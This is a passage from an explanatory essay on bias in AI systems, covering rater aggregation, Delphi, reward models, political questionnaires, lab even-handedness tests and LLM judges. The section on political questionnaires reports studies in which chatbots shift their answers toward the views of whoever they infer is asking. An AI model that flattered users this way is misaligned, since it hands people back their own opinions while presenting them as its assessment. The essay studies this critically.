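Predicting the spread keeps the disagreement visible, but a website must still delete a comment or leave it up. If it always follows the likelier verdict, group B loses on all 20 comments again. If it picks a verdict at random with odds of 70 to 30, group B gets its way on about six of them. But the website could then treat identical comments differently, and agreement with a randomly chosen rater on the disputed comments would fall from 70 to 58 percent.

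Predicting each rater separately requires enough answers from each person. This method suits a filter that hides comments only from the person who dislikes them, but it doesn't help much with deletion, which affects everyone.

Survey researchers routinely use weights to correct for unrepresentative samples, and Elle does so where suitable weights exist. If 60 percent of the population belongs to group B, weighting the raters to match would reverse the verdict on all 20 comments. But the developer must first choose a population, which could be the country's residents, the website's users or the people the comments are about. Each person also belongs to many groups at once, a point Hu made about calibration.

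The best choice depends on what the raters disagree about. A majority vote may be fair for deciding whether a hobby forum allows swearing. If the disputed comments are insults aimed at group B, its three raters may be better judges of the harm than the other seven. If the groups disagree about a fact, such as whether a vaccine works, no way of counting votes will show which group is right.

### Delphi

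A model that predicts moral opinions can easily become a source of moral verdicts. An early example is Delphi, which Jiang, Hwang and colleagues presented in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021). They trained this language model on 1.7 million crowdsourced judgments about everyday situations. Delphi called killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child OK, and killing a bear to please a child wrong. It gave the right judgment on 92.8 percent of situations it had not seen, compared with 60.2 percent for GPT-3, a leading language model of the period. The public sent Delphi more than four million queries.

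The comparison with GPT-3 somewhat favors Delphi, because only Delphi was trained on judgments from the same collection as the test. The researchers acknowledge that Delphi was prone to "pervasive biases and inconsistencies". The 92.8 percent score is a poor measure of those biases, because an answer that reflected a prejudice the raters shared would count as correct, as it does in a model of an admissions panel.

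Jiang and colleagues call Delphi "descriptive", meaning that it predicts what people think is right. They compare it to a procedure the philosopher John Rawls proposed in 1951 for finding patterns in many people's moral opinions. Rawls later added that principles of justice can overrule widely held beliefs. Delphi covers only the first part of this method, the search for patterns, so even by its creators' account its answers about right and wrong are not final.

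Talat and colleagues objected in *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), which describes Delphi as a model trained "to output moral prescriptions". Delphi's wording supports this description, since "it's wrong" is a verdict that doesn't show who holds that view or how many people disagree. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022), which tested Delphi with standard ethics questionnaires, argues that people need to know whose moral views such a machine expresses.

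Better wording would fix part of the problem. "Nine out of ten of our raters called this wrong" is a claim about the raters, and anyone with the data could check it. But however modestly its makers describe it, a prediction of what raters would say works as a rule once another system acts on it. According to Jiang and colleagues, other researchers have used Delphi to steer programs toward social norms in interactive stories and to help detect unsafe dialogue. A reward model's predictions also work as a rule when developers use them to train a chatbot.

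### Whose opinions reward models reflect

Elle tested seven publicly available reward models on 493 questions from American opinion surveys. For each question, Elle turned the rewards for the possible answers into percentages and compared them with the answers of 60 groups, defined by traits such as age, income and religion. Elle scored closeness from 0 (no match) to 1 (a perfect match).

The models differed in how well they matched people overall. On a second dataset, of conversations between people and chatbots, their scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.93. But the models tended to match the same groups best. On the survey questions, the average correlation between two models' rankings of the groups was 0.67. It was 0.91 for income groups but only 0.05 for groups defined by US citizenship. The models matched Southerners with less formal education best and people with more extreme political views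 less well.

The last finding may partly reflect the method. If a reward model gives both answers to a yes-or-no question the same reward, the method converts the rewards to 50 percent each. The model will then look closer to a group that splits 55 to 45 than to one that splits 95 to 5, even though it doesn't share the first group's opinions. Elle also collected most of the data in 2024, so newer reward models may behave differently.

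Elle tried three kinds of prompt that told reward models whose view to take, such as an instruction to answer as if the respondent were female. The effects were small, and most models matched the intended group better without the prompt. Developers who want to predict each rater's judgments therefore can't rely on just describing the rater to an existing reward model.

The views of people other than raters also shape a reward model. Developers usually build one from an existing language model, and Christian and colleagues show that the choice of starting model affects which answers it rewards. They compare two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data, one built from Google's Gemma and the other from Meta's Llama. When a prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, the Gemma version gave its highest rewards to forms of "Love" and the Llama version to forms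 of "Freedom". Across ten leading reward models and 54 prompts, the Llama-based models tended to favor words about individual achievement, and the Gemma-based models words about relationships.

The researchers then trained their own reward models from small versions of Llama and Gemma, using identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed only during the first third of training. Closing most of it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. Another team's pair of reward models still had a large gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, possibly because the training method preserved more of the starting model.

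This is an example of inductive bias. Raters' choices between ordinary chatbot answers are little evidence of what they consider the greatest thing ever, so the answer depends on the starting model. The starting model affects the final chatbot both through the original probabilities in the formula and through the rewards. The chatbot's values therefore come partly from the starting model's training text, which was written by people nobody chose as raters. The experiments tested mainly one-word answers, so they don't show how large the effect is in a long conversation.

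### Political questionnaires

Many studies have found that chatbots give left-leaning answers to political questionnaires. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) examined whether the answers depend on who is asking. They gave three questionnaires to six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and collected 30,990 responses. The table covers the 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differed most.

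| How the question begins | Share of answers closer to Democrats' than Republicans' |
|---|---|
| No introduction | 70–77% |
| "As a progressive Democrat…" | 85–93% |
| "As a conservative Republican…" | 14–43% |

Törnberg and Schimmel also asked the models what answer the person wanted to hear. The models picked the option Democrats prefer 75 percent of the time when the person wasn't introduced, and 19 percent of the time when the person was introduced as a conservative Republican. When the models were asked to guess who was posing the questions, 94 percent of the responses named a researcher, pollster or academic. Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that a questionnaire partly measures how a model adapts to the person it infers is asking.

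The large swing is strong evidence that one questionnaire cannot predict how a model will answer a particular user. The evidence is less clear that the models lean left because they infer that the asker is an academic. When Törnberg and Schimmel introduced the asker as a retiree or an ordinary American, the answers moved to the right less than a tenth as much as they did for a conservative Republican. They accept that the introductions may also act partly as instructions to answer like a Republican, and they could not find a clearly neutral prompt.

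A chatbot that adapts in this way comes close to predicting each rater separately. That may be useful to a pollster who wants to know what conservatives think. But a voter who asks for the model's view of a policy may get back only her own opinion, a fault researchers call *sycophancy*.

*How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) cites studies in which a model's measured leaning also varied with the topic, the wording and the local context. Chen and Elderson Nosti (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, compare the votes a model predicts with the votes real parties cast. This comparison shows which parties a model resembles, but it can't establish which position is neutral.

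### How laboratories measure even-handedness

AI companies have developed tests that look at how a chatbot treats political requests more than at its position on a questionnaire. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. A language model grades each answer from 0 to 1 for five faults:

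- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's view
- presenting political opinions as the chatbot's own
- covering only one side
- refusing to answer without a good reason

The GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower, meaning less biased, than earlier models, the worst of which had scored 0.138. Answers to charged liberal questions were less objective than answers to charged conservative ones. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. But all responses include those about recipes and computer code. If only 1 percent of responses concerned politics, up to 1 percent of those could show signs of bias.

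Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of requests that approach the same topic from opposing sides, such as requests about Democratic and Republican health policies. A pair of responses counts as even-handed if the two responses are similarly helpful, detailed and well supported.

| Model | Even-handedness score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
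| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the responses, including its own. Fortune (2025) noted that the results appeared as the Trump administration was intensifying its campaign against "woke AI", so Anthropic had an obvious stake in a good score. To its credit, the company published its questions and grading instructions, and its own models did not come first.

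Anthropic also had GPT-5 grade a sample, and the two graders agreed on even-handedness 92 percent of the time. Human graders had agreed only 85 percent of the time in a similar exercise. Greater consistency doesn't make the models better judges, since they could make the same mistakes. The graders also differed in what they counted as even-handed. The largest gap was for Llama 4, according to the *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair as even-handed when one response sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

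Paired requests test for what Kelly would call a broken symmetry, without requiring anyone to locate the political center. A model can therefore do well on them and still lean to one side. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94 percent on Anthropic's paired requests but leaned left on all three of Törnberg and Schimmel's questionnaires, although they tested it without the standing instructions that Anthropic used.

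Someone also has to choose the pairs. Anthropic focused on American politics and gave every pair the same weight, however much voters cared about the topic. Equal treatment suits a dispute over the right level of taxation, where essays on both sides can reasonably be equally persuasive, but if one side of a dispute has its facts wrong, equally persuasive essays would mislead readers.

### Model judges and their examples

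Both companies use language models as graders because people could not check thousands of responses quickly. Developers often show these graders a few worked examples with verdicts. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) reported in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* that the balance of verdicts in the examples can change the grader's own verdicts.

The judge, a small Llama model, decided whether answers to questions about videos matched the correct ones. The researchers kept the answers fixed and changed only the four examples. For comparison, two people judged 200 answers from each of two datasets, and another AI model settled their disagreements.

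| Examples with the verdict "accept" | Answers accepted, NExT-QA | Answers accepted, MSVD-QA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 58% | 64% |
| 2 of 4 (two sets of examples) | 55% and 55.5% | 61.5% and 66% |
| 3 of 4 | 86% | 83% |
| Human consensus | 56.5% | 63.5% |

A mostly positive set of examples raised the judge's acceptance rate to 20 to 30 points above the human rate, but mostly negative examples did not lower it. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already tended to accept answers and that positive examples strengthened this tendency. They did not test this explanation directly. They also used only one judge model and one mostly positive set, which had a different mix of question types. But the answers being judged were the same each time, so the change must have come from the examples.

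Balancing the examples corrected the judge's overall acceptance rate but not its individual verdicts. With one balanced set, the judge wrongly accepted 40 of the 200 NExT-QA answers and wrongly rejected 42. These errors nearly canceled out in the acceptance rate, but the judge disagreed with the human consensus on 41 percent of the answers.

The experiment wasn't about politics, and larger models may be more reliable judges. But if a political grader behaved the same way, giving it mostly examples of even-handed responses would raise every chatbot's score, and a company could mistake the increase for progress.

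### Whether removing bias has an end point

Rudolph, Shech and Tamir, in *Bias, Machine Learning, and Conceptual Engineering*, object that the word "de-biasing" suggests there is a neutral state that developers could reach regardless of which norms they accept. They argue that the goal of de-biasing depends on what is wrong with the generalization a model has learned.

Some generalizations are false. In 2017 about 85 percent of American nurses were women, so a model that links nurses with female pronouns 95 percent of the time overrepresents them. A natural target for correcting the model is 85 percent, although a developer still has to choose which country and year to use.

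Other generalizations are true only because of social conditions that could change. If social pressures explain why so many nurses are women, a developer may not want to reinforce the pattern. She could aim for a model that represents 70 percent or 50 percent of nurses as women, but she can't use employment statistics to choose between those targets. Either choice would make the model less accurate about nurses today, which is the dilemma Deery and Bailey describe.

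A generalization can be true and stable but unfair to use. Women are shorter than men on average, but a coach who rejects a woman from a basketball team for that reason, without considering her height or skill, treats her unfairly. More accurate statistics would not fix this. The developer needs a rule about when a model may judge an individual by a group average, and people disagree about what that rule should be.

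Developers often write such rules themselves. Rudolph and colleagues describe systems in which raters rank answers by the developer's guidelines, such as a ban on stereotypes. The reward model then learns to predict how raters apply those guidelines, so its target includes the developer's values and may differ from what the raters personally prefer. Because few institutions can afford to train the largest models, Rudolph and colleagues worry that a handful of them could gain great influence over how everyone else thinks.

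The companies' own tests don't clearly establish what score would make a model unbiased either. Even the reference answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity do not score zero for bias. Anthropic observes that the more aspects of even-handedness a test covers, the fewer models will pass. Almost no model would pass if both responses in a pair had to use words like "although" in the same place. Anthropic says it chose enough aspects to detect bias without making the standard impossibly high. That is reasonable, but it means the pass mark is partly a matter of convenience.

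A chatbot can avoid taking sides on some questions by explaining several views, as Anthropic wants Claude to do where people lack a factual or moral consensus. Someone must still decide which questions those are. A program that deletes comments does not have this option, because it must either delete a comment or leave it up.

A developer could give the ten-rater model a definite goal, such as agreeing with both groups equally often. If the model sided with each group on ten of the 20 disputed comments, it would agree with every rater 90 percent of the time. Any such even split would meet the goal exactly, so the goal doesn't determine which group the model should side with on a particular comment.
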